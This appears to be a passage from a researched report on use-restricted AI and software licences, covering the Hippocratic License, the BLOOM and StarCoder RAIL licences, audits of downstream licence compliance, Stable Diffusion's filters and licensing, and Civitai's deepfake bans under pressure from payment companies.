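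Early versions of the Hippocratic License had practical faults too. Mitchell (2020), in *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*, noticed that version 2.0 let users switch to any later version published on a website. The text did not specify who controlled the site or how they would decide on changes, so a developer who adopted the licence could not know what terms might come next.

Ehmke founded the Organization for Ethical Source in 2020 to promote licences of this kind. Lawyers at Corporate Accountability Lab, a human rights group, helped write version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License, released in October 2021. The licence takes its standards from international agreements such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and developers can add optional sections on particular causes. In *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021), Corporate Accountability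 Lab called it the most enforceable ethical open software licence to date and wanted it to give victims of human rights violations a remedy. That would address a weakness of ordinary licences, which leave enforcement to the developer.

The licence's promoters counted hundreds of projects that had adopted it, including Animate.css, a collection of ready-made animations for web pages. That is still a tiny number for open-source software, and The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*, part of a guide for researchers, describes adoption of such licences as "relatively limited".

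### The dispute over ethical clauses

Perens mainly objected that the first Hippocratic License tried to add to the whole of criminal and civil law in one sentence. People disagree about what counts as harm, and he pointed out that even a just war harms those who lose it. He also argued that a free program can harm someone economically by putting the maker of a paid one out of business. This last example is a stretch, because the license covered only knowing harm to underprivileged people, but a company's lawyers would have to consider how broadly a court might read the clause.

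The human rights standards in later versions of the Hippocratic License are more definite than "harm", but many come from agreements written for governments, and a company still has to work out what they require of it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) warned that a company that builds Hippocratic-licensed code into a product could itself be in breach if people accuse one of its customers of violating privacy. IBM's lawyers had worried about IBM's customers for the same reason.

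Another objection is that ethical clauses divide the pool of code that developers can freely combine. Some open-source licences, such as version 3 of the GNU General Public License, require people who pass on the code to pass on the same freedoms. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* acknowledges that nobody can therefore add a use restriction to code released under these licences, although Apache 2.0 allows it. If many projects wrote their own bans, a developer combining their code would have to comply with all of them. The blocked releases at Apache show how much disruption one sentence in a small library could cause.

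Enforcement is doubtful as well. Perens thought it unlikely that a court would use a copyright licence to change what a violator does, and noted that many of the worst offenders are governments, which copyright law may not reach. The Organization for Ethical Source, which supports such restrictions, concedes in *The Hippocratic License* that the licence cannot prevent abuses outright and can only "create friction", for example by making it more expensive for a contractor such as Palantir to serve ICE. A contractor faces that extra cost only if the restricted code is hard to replace, and PHP's developers showed that a determined project can replace such code.

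The better argument for ethical clauses is that licences have effects beyond the threat of lawsuits. *Stronger Together* (2023), a paper on ethics and law in machine learning, describes licences as social institutions that set norms within a community. On this view, developers who choose the GNU General Public License also commit to values about sharing, and Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) apply the same idea to harmful uses. A clause that never reaches a court might still give employees something to cite when they object to a contract, although Chef's employees objected without one.

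Supporters also want contributors to have a say in how others use their work. Ehmke stood for the OSI's board in early 2020 and lost. Langel (2020), in *How can we as a community help empower authors outside license agreements?*, argued that the OSI still could not ignore a concern that had become mainstream among developers, and that it should look for solutions other than approving ethical licences. His evidence that the concern was mainstream was a poll on his own Twitter account, which is a poor guide to developers' views in general.

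Lerna shows how hard it is to give every contributor a say through a licence. The ban expressed Kyle's view of ICE, but it also applied to code from people who had contributed under the plain MIT licence and never agreed to a ban. A project that adopts an ethical clause at the start avoids this problem, because people can read the terms before they contribute.

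## Use restrictions written by the BLOOM and StarCoder communities

Unlike Lerna's developers, the large research collaborations BigScience and BigCode wrote their bans before releasing their models. BigScience made BLOOM, a language model, in 2022, and BigCode made StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, in 2023. Both chose a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL).

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the organisations that built and run Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They were concerned that companies trained most large language models in private, with no oversight from other researchers (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022, *BigScience*). The project won a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, so public money paid for the training. According to the model's documentation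 in *Stronger Together*, the participants were volunteers or had an agreement with their employer. Akiki and colleagues traced contributions from 308 of them, living in 38 countries.

The participants also wrote an ethical charter. They debated its values in fortnightly meetings and adopted the final version through a questionnaire, so that people who had no time for the meetings could still have a say. The uses that the licence forbids are based on the charter and BLOOM's known limitations.

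*BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, presents the licence as a balance between unrestricted access and responsible use. BigScience released BLOOM's source code under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that doesn't restrict use, and applied use restrictions only to the model. In the preamble to the model's licence, BigScience (2022) denied that it wanted to impose its values on users, but said it would take "tangible steps" against inappropriate uses.

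BigScience gave up little by adopting these restrictions. It had no product to sell and no customers whose lawyers might object, and its computing time came from a grant that listed responsibility among the project's values. BLOOM's licence therefore counts as untested on the fourth test, which is whether a developer kept a commitment when it had something to lose by doing so.

### BigCode and StarCoder

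BigCode borrowed BigScience's way of working but was led by two companies, Hugging Face and the business software company ServiceNow. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had 675 participants from 62 countries by May 2023. Anyone with a research background could join a working group, and a steering committee led by one person from each company settled disputes that the groups could not. The companies supplied the computing power and the equivalent of six full-time employees, and the project estimated that volunteers gave at least as much time as those employees. Hugging Face also paid $39,000 to crowd workers, who marked personal information in samples of code.

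In *How we manage IP*, BigCode committed to releasing every model under an open RAIL licence. It argued in its FAQ that a model's creators should do as much as they can to prevent harm from it while still releasing it openly.

The companies also needed terms that businesses would accept. *StarCoder* (2023) describes the model's licence as a "more commercially viable version" of the earlier one. At least six of the licence's thirteen co-authors worked for ServiceNow or Hugging Face.

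Some of BigCode's safety measures did not depend on a licence. BigCode let programmers withdraw their code from the training data, and 44 had done so by the time it trained StarCoder. It also masked names, email addresses and passwords in the data. These protections apply whoever uses the model, whether or not they read the licence. But removing someone's code from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

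### What the licences allow and forbid

Each licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model, including commercially, free of charge and without a time limit. Users must agree to a list of forbidden uses, thirteen for BLOOM and fourteen for StarCoder. Both lists include breaking the law, exploiting children, harassing people, and publishing the model's output without disclosing that a machine produced it.

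BigCode added a ban on malware, an obvious risk with a model that writes code, but narrowed several of BigScience's bans. AboutCode reproduces the full texts of both licenses in *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* and *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*.

| Subject | BLOOM licence (2022) | StarCoder licence (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | No medical advice or interpretation of results | No medical advice or interpretation intended to replace a professional's |
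| Courts, police, immigration and asylum | No generating information for use in these processes | No fully automated decisions in these processes |
| Discrimination | No use that intends it or has that effect | No use that intends it |
| Malware | No specific ban | Forbidden |
| New versions of the model | Users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest one | No such duty |

BLOOM's terms bar an immigration office from using the model to summarise asylum applications for its staff, while StarCoder's terms seem to allow this as long as a person makes the decisions. If a company's hiring tool disadvantaged older applicants, the company would breach BLOOM's terms even if it never meant to discriminate. It would breach StarCoder's terms only if it meant to discriminate or broke the law. These changes make the bans easier for businesses to comply with, but reduce the protection they give.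 Both models have a RAIL licence, so checking the licence type alone would not reveal the difference.

Dropping the duty to update weakened the licence less. The RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes these licences and helped write BLOOM's, explains that BigScience had included the duty to move users off a version with a serious fault. Some users feared they would have to pay to adopt every new version, even a worse one.

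The flow-down clause requires anyone who shares the model or a modified version to pass on the bans and provide a copy of the licence. Sharing includes letting people use the model over the internet, so a company cannot avoid the clause by keeping the weights on its own servers. Modified versions include new models trained on the original's output to imitate it.

BigCode made this clause more flexible too. BLOOM's licence requires people to pass on its own list of bans, whereas StarCoder's also allows a similar list that achieves the same purpose. In BigCode's example, a company that adapts StarCoder to power a coding assistant has to put the bans in its customers' terms of service, but can reword them to match its other contracts.

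Neither licence has a general termination clause like the one in Google's terms for its older Gemma models. Users expressly lose rights only if they sue someone for patent infringement over the model. BLOOM's copyright permission is "irrevocable", so BigScience would have to argue that the permission never covered the forbidden use.

BigCode's lawyers made that argument easier by removing the word "irrevocable" and making compliance with the bans a condition of the permission. Henderson and Lemley explain that under American law, a copyright owner can sue for infringement only over limits tied directly to the permission. Breaking a separate promise in the same document is at most a breach of contract.

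Both licences also give the licensor the right to restrict misuse remotely. BigCode concedes that StarCoder has no built-in mechanism for this, so the right matters only where a company hosts the model.

### What became of the projects and their licences

BigScience, a temporary workshop, held its closing event in 2022. The RAIL Initiative still names BigScience's working groups as governing the BLOOM licence, and the licensor is "the participants of BigScience". As a result, no single organisation is clearly responsible for enforcing the terms.

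Other developers reused the text of BLOOM's licence. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, people kept asking whether they were allowed to redistribute BLOOM, so BigScience and the initiative published a general version of the licence with "Open" in its name. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released under an adaptation of this version, and BigCode also based StarCoder's licence on it.

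BigCode released a successor to StarCoder in February 2024, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) cites the same licence agreement. An audit from July 2026 still lists the original StarCoder under an AI-specific licence. BigCode's commitment therefore passes the first test, which is whether the current version still includes it.

Licences of this type spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one by the end of 2023. In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found them on 12.1% (about 78,000) of the roughly 650,000 models on Hugging Face that had any licence. Open-source licences covered 61.5%. These counts include company licences with lists of forbidden uses, such as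 those for Meta's Llama and Google's older Gemma models, so they don't measure how many developers followed the two research communities.

Smaller developers also showed some interest. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that let people assemble a RAIL licence from ready-made clauses, and users created 308 licences in fourteen months. Several of these researchers had helped create RAIL licences, so they had a stake in the result. A licence generated on the site may also never be applied to a model that anyone uses.

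At least one research project dropped its use restrictions. The developers of Dolma, a collection of text for training language models, replaced a licence that forbade certain uses with one that didn't. McDuff and colleagues say this made it possible to release the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. A flow-down clause can thus give developers a reason to drop a ban, because carrying the ban forward limits the licences they can choose for later work.

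### Two audits of licence labels

The second test is whether a commitment reaches downstream versions. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have published two large, relevant audits. In both, they group RAIL licences with company licences such as Llama's as machine-learning licences, here called AI-specific licences.

For the first audit, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 1.6 million models and about 365,000 datasets. They selected the 9,112 models with more than twenty "likes" and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for Python files that named them. They analysed each file's structure to confirm that the program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left about 136,000 repositories (each holding one project's code) that used 6,999 of the models. They then used a scanning tool to identify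 the licences in each repository.

The audit compared the model's licence with the repository's in 362,424 links between the two. The licences conflicted in 35.5% of links, usually because a permissive licence had replaced stricter terms. Only 0.4% of links from models with an AI-specific licence led to a repository that also had one. The overall conflict rate is much less striking because it includes the many models with permissive licences, which are easy to comply with.

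The 35.5% figure also depends on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own rules for AI-specific licences, which require an application to include the model's original terms. When they tested the same links against two existing compatibility tables without such rules, they found conflicts in only 3.2% and 1.1% of them. They consider the older tables inadequate for AI, which is reasonable, but most of the conflicts they report therefore rest on their reading of what an AI licence requires of an application.

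The second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed licences over a longer route. It traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that used the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. The audit measured how well licences survived in the remaining 87,639 chains.

Models that used a dataset with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence in 55.8% of cases, but applications that used a model with one kept it in only 4.2%. Permissive licences were kept from dataset through to application in 95.1% of cases, while no type with stricter obligations was kept in more than 7%.

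The two audits studied different samples, so the change from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't show progress. The first included popular models whether or not their developers had disclosed any training data. The second could include only models that listed their datasets, which just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. Its authors don't know whether developers who list their datasets are more careful about licences than others.

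The audits also counted different things. The first counted links between models and repositories, while the second counted chains from dataset to model to application, so it counted the same model and application once for each of the model's datasets. One popular model in the second audit has 21 listed datasets and 1,656 applications, and could account for almost 35,000 chains. A few widely used models can therefore change the percentages substantially.

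Repositories with several licences may explain some of the remaining difference. The second audit counted a licence type as kept if it appeared anywhere among an application's licences. The first audit found more than 513,000 licence labels in its 136,000 repositories. If that audit compared each label separately, a repository that kept a RAIL licence but also contained four pieces of MIT-licensed code would have counted as one success and four failures.

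### What the StarCoder figures show

The second audit found 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence. Of these, 314 (98%) did not have an AI-specific licence. Someone who read one of those 314 applications' licences would not learn that StarCoder's terms forbid malware or fully automated asylum decisions.

Whether any of the 314 developers broke StarCoder's licence depends on what their programs do. Suppose a student writes a program that suggests improvements to code, and publishes it under the MIT licence. The program downloads StarCoder from Hugging Face, and the student's repository holds no copy of the model. The student has therefore shared only code, which StarCoder's licence does not cover. Anyone who runs the program has to download StarCoder from Hugging Face, where BigCode requires them to accept the licence first. The bans therefore apply directly to that user,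 even though they appear nowhere in the student's repository.

Under the licence's definition, a start-up that runs StarCoder on its own servers and lets customers use it through a website is sharing the model, so it must bind those customers to the bans. It would normally do this in its terms of service, which an audit of GitHub repositories does not cover. The label on the start-up's code, whether MIT or RAIL, therefore doesn't show whether it has complied.

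The clearest breach would be a repository that includes a modified copy of StarCoder and offers it under MIT terms alone. The audit does not report how many of the 314 applications do this. It also does not check whether people who publish an adapted model on Hugging Face keep the original's restrictions, which would be the most direct test of a flow-down clause. It traces chains from datasets to models to applications, but not from one model to another.

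A breach of the flow-down clause would not prove that anyone had used StarCoder for harm. For example, a program that helps students find errors in their homework could be released without the required use restrictions and still harm nobody. Meanwhile, a criminal who wants to write malware can download the model, accept the terms and ignore them.

The high survival rate of permissive licences is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the first audit, 91.9% of applications built on permissively licensed models had a permissive licence, but so did 91.1% of all repositories with a licence. Most developers apparently put their usual licence on their own code without considering the model's. The same habit therefore makes a permissive model's licence appear to survive and a RAIL model's appear to be lost.

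Developers often neglect the terms of permissive licences too, even the duty to keep copyright notices. A third audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that only 5.75% of applications using models with complete notices had preserved those notices. Carelessness about paperwork probably explains more of the lost RAIL labels than any wish to escape the bans.

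The audits show that application labels are a poor way to tell people about a ban. A hospital that buys software built on a RAIL model may not know that the model's terms restrict medical advice. Jewitt and colleagues therefore advise rights holders to add contracts or controlled access, and suggest that Hugging Face and GitHub warn users when the licences in a chain conflict.

### Whether anyone could enforce the bans

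A developer who discovered a clear breach might still have no legal remedy. Henderson and Lemley mainly doubt that copyright protects a model's weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and although a developer chooses the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of weights. They compare the developer to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, which the US Copyright Office does not regard as authorship. They also argue that weights are functional because they are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not protect procedures.

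Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled programs, which copyright protects even though they are also long strings of numbers that no person can easily read. They argue that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights. A developer seeking copyright could instead claim that the weights contain a protected collection of training data, but developers rarely own that data, and the claim would help the writers and artists who are suing AI companies for copying their work.

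BigCode's licence relies on contract law as well as copyright. Users accept its terms before they download the model, and if a court strikes out one part, the rest stays in force. This is the best answer to the copyright objection, and BigCode had it in place before Henderson and Lemley published their article. But some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law allows people to copy, and a person who gets StarCoder from another site or a friend may never have accepted the terms.

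It may also be unclear who has the right to sue. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of these licences, gives a hypothetical example in which a company improves a BigScience model and someone misuses the improved version. The right to sue for infringement normally belongs to whoever owns the part that was copied, which could be BigScience's contributors, the company, or both. As a possible way around this, the critique cites a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, against the television manufacturer Vizio for not providing source code that an open-source licence required. The Conservancy had not written the software, but argued that it could enforce the licence because it had bought the televisions. If courts accepted similar arguments about RAIL licences, people whom the bans are meant to protect might be able to sue, but they would first have to show that the licence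 was intended to benefit them.

The RAIL Initiative treats court as a last resort. It advises developers to contact the person who broke the terms, since the breach may be a mistake, and then to ask the hosting site to remove the model. Outsiders can also report a model to the site. These steps are quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and they don't require a judge to decide whether weights have copyright. They work best against people who publish an adapted model without the use restrictions, because the evidence is public, but they do little about private use of a downloaded copy.

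There is hardly any record of enforcement. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues acknowledged that no court had tested these clauses. They cite Henderson and Lemley's article but do not try to rebut its argument about copyright. The best-known action by an open developer is Meta's 2023 attempt to get unofficial copies of its first Llama model taken down. Meta was trying to control who had the model, not how they used it, and it gave up as copies spread and people contested its requests.

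Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses of AI directly, so that the rules apply to everyone regardless of which terms they accepted. McDuff and colleagues see detection as the more urgent problem, and describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find programs that use a RAIL model, but cannot easily identify what those programs are for. The researchers suggest public complaint systems, hidden marks in a model's output and ways to identify a model from its behaviour.

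They expect that, without such tools, some developers will try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks before releasing them. A skilled user could undo this with further training, although that takes more effort than ignoring a licence.

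## Stable Diffusion's restrictions under pressure from users and payment companies

Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn written descriptions into images, brought RAIL licences, previously used by research projects, to the general public. Unlike BigScience, the London start-up Stability AI, which promoted Stable Diffusion, had investors, a paid online service and many users who wanted to make sexual images.

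### The first release

Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on the first model, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI's staff and two research groups, EleutherAI and LAION, supported them. Researchers got the model on 10 August 2022 and the public got it on 22 August, according to the timeline in TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a timeline of all Stable Diffusion release dates?* That left twelve days to learn from the limited release.

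Stable Diffusion's licence was adapted from BLOOM's and had a similar clause requiring anyone who redistributed the model to pass on its use restrictions. Willison (2022) noted a week later that the forbidden uses included generating false information.

Stability AI also packaged the model with a classifier that screened its output. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust this filter, which was there to remove images "that may not be desired by the model user". Such a filter helps people avoid seeing nude images by accident, but it doesn't protect a woman whose face someone else wants to put on one, because that person controls the filter.

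In September Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, urged the White House to act against releases like Stable Diffusion's, with export controls if necessary. In her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she called the release unsafe and objected that anyone could use the model "without any hard restrictions". Investors still backed Stability AI, which announced on 17 October that it had raised $101 million.

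### The dispute over version 1.5

Three days later Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling it a leak of the company's intellectual property. The argument took place in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page. julien-c, the Hugging Face employee who started the thread, marked the model as disputed and invited both companies to explain themselves there.

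Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He wrote that Esser and Rombach had developed the model and that it was under the RAIL licence. He thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

Stability AI had held version 1.5 back at least partly for safety reasons. Daniel Jeffries, its chief information officer, wrote at the time that the company had slowed down because regulators and the public wanted it to do more against illegal and harmful uses. His account fits the date of Eshoo's letter, but Stability AI, which had just raised $101 million, also had a commercial reason to publish the next version itself. Many users in the thread thanked Runway. Some had been waiting for weeks, and one argued that the delay was pointless because people had switched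 off the filter in version 1.4 almost immediately.

The licence for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion lets anyone distribute modified copies, but it does not oblige developers to publish their modified models. Another user therefore went too far in claiming that nobody could steal version 1.5 because Runway and Stability AI had built it from those versions. Stability AI's main difficulty was that Runway already had the weights and had helped to create them. Hugging Face knew of no agreement between the companies about who could release them, and Stability AI never publicly produced one.

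When several organisations hold the same weights, any one of them can end a delay by publishing the model. Stability AI had no veto over release, even though it paid for the computing power. If two of three partners decide after testing that a model needs another month of work, the third can still publish it that afternoon, leaving the public no safer than if nobody had run the tests. Partners can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before training starts, who may approve a release, and by limiting who receives a copy of the weights.

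Removing the model later was no more effective. Version 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page until August 2024, eight months after Stanford researchers had identified it as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". The researchers had also found links to child abuse images in LAION's database, the source of the model's training data. Runway took the model down days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company why it was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. A user called ZXC172 then offered an "archival re-upload" on Hugging Face under the title *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

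### Version 2 and the filtered training data

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data instead of relying again on an adjustable filter. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes a message from the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explaining the decision: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them, so Stability AI had to leave out one or the other.

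To find the images, the company used a detector from LAION that scores how likely a picture is to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. It excluded every picture that scored above 0.1 from version 2.0's training data, a threshold described as "conservative" in the model's documentation on Microsoft Azure. A beach photograph that scored 0.2 would therefore have been removed along with the pornography. As a result, the training data had far fewer pictures of people, and users found such pictures harder to generate.

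Users accused Stability AI of censorship. One group of critics, Unstable Diffusion, wanted image models without restrictions and planned to raise money for its own models on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Kickstarter suspended the campaign in December.

Users were also angry that version 2.0 no longer imitated famous artists or drew celebrities well. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* attributed this to deliberate removal of celebrity images and artists' names. Mostaque denied it, saying the company had replaced OpenAI's component for interpreting the user's words with one from LAION that had learned many fewer celebrities and artists. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits played a part. Mostaque's account is technically plausible,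 and if it is right, the model became worse at faking celebrities largely by accident.

On 7 December 2022, about two weeks after version 2.0, Stability AI released version 2.1. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," the company wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). It had trained version 2.0 further on data filtered with a threshold of 0.98 instead of 0.1, which excluded only images that the detector scored as almost certainly adult content. Stability AI said the new filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes.

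Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 does not by itself show that the company almost entirely abandoned its commitment. If the detector gives most pornography a score of 0.99, a threshold of 0.98 still removes most of it and restores mainly beach photographs. Version 2.1 also continued training from version 2.0, so much of its training had used the stricter filter. The company kept the commitment in a weaker form, and weakened it because of complaints rather than new safety tests.

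Stability AI never expected the filter to bind people who adapted the model. Mostaque told critics that they could train sexual content back in, and he compared the model to a pizza base on which users put their own toppings. He argued that the company should publish the cleaner base because adding something to a model is much easier than removing it. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid supplying the harmful capability directly, but the second test, whether a commitment reaches downstream versions, then depends on the people who adapt the model. Users who didn't want to retrain the model could also keep using version 1.5.

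### Stable Diffusion 3 and the company's need for money

The next major version, Stable Diffusion XL, came out in July 2023, still under a RAIL licence and free for commercial use. Stability AI could not afford to offer those terms for long. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the company had less than $5 million of revenue in the first quarter of that year and lost more than $30 million. Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024.

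In June 2024 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. Businesses had to pay, starting at $20 a month for small ones. In response, Civitai, the main site for sharing adapted image models, temporarily banned the new model and anything trained on images it generated. Civitai objected that the licence was unclear and might give Stability AI, or a future owner, too much power over models other people had made.

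Later that month, investors including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, rescued the company with about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave around $100 million of debt. On 5 July Stability AI replaced the disputed terms with its Community License, which is free for anyone with annual revenue below $1 million. Stable Diffusion 3.5, released that October, has the same licence. The new money probably made it easier to give up small customers' fees, but Civitai's ban and poor reviews of the model were already reason enough to change the terms.

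Setting the commercial conditions beside the safety conditions shows how little the 2024 dispute had to do with preventing harm.

| Release or change | Conditions that protect revenue | Conditions meant to limit harm |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 1.4 and 1.5, 2022 | None | Banned uses listed in the licence; adjustable filter on output |
| Versions 2.0 and 2.1, 2022 | None | Banned uses listed in the licence; sexual images filtered from training data |
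| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, June 2024 | Payment for any commercial use | Separate acceptable use policy |
| Community License, July 2024 | Payment above $1 million in annual revenue | Separate acceptable use policy |
| New acceptable use policy, July 2025 | Unchanged | Policy extended to all sexually explicit content |

Civitai could force a change because Stability AI needed the people who adapt models and share them on the site. Their work makes a model more useful to everyone else, at no cost to its developer. Civitai used that leverage to oppose the commercial terms, not the list of forbidden uses.

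The move from a RAIL licence to a separate policy mattered for safety because it made the bans easier to change. The RAIL licence contained its own list of bans, and its copyright permission was "irrevocable", so Stability AI could not add a ban to a model that people already had. The Community License refers to a policy that the company can rewrite. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI used this power to forbid sexually explicit content in general, including legal images of fictional adults. It is uncertain whether a court would apply the new ban to someone who had downloaded a model under the old policy.

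By then Stability AI had little to lose from such a ban. It was selling to film studios and advertisers, who would rather not use a supplier that also serves pornographers, and the advertising group WPP had invested in it that March. The ban went further than anything in the 2022 licence, but it is weak evidence on the fourth test, whether a developer keeps a commitment that hurts its business. The retreat on version 2.1 is better evidence, because the company relied on the enthusiasm of the users who were complaining then.

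### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai had far more direct control over deepfakes than Stability AI. People who want a model to draw a particular person usually train a small add-on file for a base model such as Stable Diffusion. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) identified nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these models, 96% were of women, and many of the descriptions indicated a sexual purpose. Making one could take as few as twenty photographs and fifteen minutes on a powerful graphics card.

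A licence or a payment company's written rules can go unenforced for a long time. The RAIL licence already banned harassment and illegal uses, yet Civitai's business encouraged models of real people. In 2023 the site let users post "bounties", which rewarded whoever made the best model to their specification with a virtual currency that people could buy with real money. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many requests were for celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women, and that at least one was for a private person. Its *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that the payment company Stripe was handling Civitai's payments at the time, although it refused to serve the adult industry.

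In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site kept models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped users from earning money from them.

Despite these concessions, Civitai told users on 19 May that it was losing its card processor and that from 23 May they could no longer buy its virtual currency or start memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May it announced the removal of every model and image of a real person. Civitai said in *Policy Update* (2025) that this was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that it had to finish the removal that week.

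The demand for the ban thus came from companies that might replace the lost processor. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* noted that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Three days before the announcement, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The law may have made payment companies more cautious, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs, but the deadline in Civitai's notice came from the payment partners.

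Civitai is the clearest case of commercial pressure making an open AI platform's rules stricter. It sells virtual currency and can't operate normally without card payments, so in a week it made changes it had declined to make for about two years. No one had to prove a breach of the Stable Diffusion licence or decide whether copyright protects a model's weights.

Payment companies are nonetheless poor at enforcing safety commitments. They were protecting themselves from legal and reputational risk, and their demands only partly matched the harm. Their pressure removed models for faking nude images of women, but also content depicting legal fetishes with invented characters. The ban on real people covered even images suitable for children, such as a respectful portrait of a politician. The people whose faces were in the models had no part in the negotiations, and a payment company that later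 saw less risk could relax its conditions without consulting them.

### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve the affected models. Users organised to save the files, and more than 5,000 were soon on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one in seven, if the count of nearly 35,000 is roughly right. Hugging Face hosts files for free and earns much of its money from businesses, so card payment processors probably have less influence over it than over Civitai.

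Many users and model makers moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July 2025 it too announced restrictions on sexual content and on depictions of real celebrities, citing pressure from payment processors. Payment companies can therefore restrict a community even after it moves to another commercial site, which a licensor such as Stability AI has never managed to do. But they cannot restrict copies on private computers or sites that need no card payments.

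The ban still made it harder to fake images of an acquaintance. Before May 2025, someone who wanted to do this could find models, instructions and paid help on one large site. Afterwards they had to look for an archive or train a model alone, and an archive would not have a model of a new victim's face. Some people will persist, but others will give up. Nobody appears to have measured how many fewer deepfakes were made as a result.

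### What deepfake developers thought they could control

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), a study done before Stable Diffusion existed, examines how volunteers on an open-source deepfake project thought about misuse. The project's software replaces one person's face with another's in a video. Its leaders had published a statement against non-consensual and other unethical uses, and had banned even discussion of sexual material in its chat rooms. The researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics.

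Widder interviewed eleven people, including leaders, moderators and users of the software. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and two took place by text chat. All participants were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. The team also watched discussions in the project's chat rooms and on its GitHub page, then sorted the interview transcripts by recurring themes.

Most participants believed they could do little about how others used the program. They had released it under the GNU General Public License, which allows any use, and one said of that choice, "There is no takesies-backsies." He was largely right, because changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But Widder and colleagues point out that at least one leader who complained about having no control had helped choose the licence.

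The leaders had considered a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes. Many participants saw no point in either, since anyone could delete the code. One leader thought a filter might do harm, because users would move to a fork without the filter or the project's moderators. This objection is serious, and something similar happened when Stability AI filtered version 2 and users stayed with version 1.5.

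Another participant disagreed. He thought many people who wanted to make abusive pornography had no interest in how the software worked, so a restriction would stop them even if good programmers could remove it. Widder and colleagues similarly argue that the effort a tool demands affects how people use it, and that the developers were wrong to treat a safeguard as worthless unless it was unbreakable. Their interviews cannot show how many people a filter would have deterred, since the project never built one.

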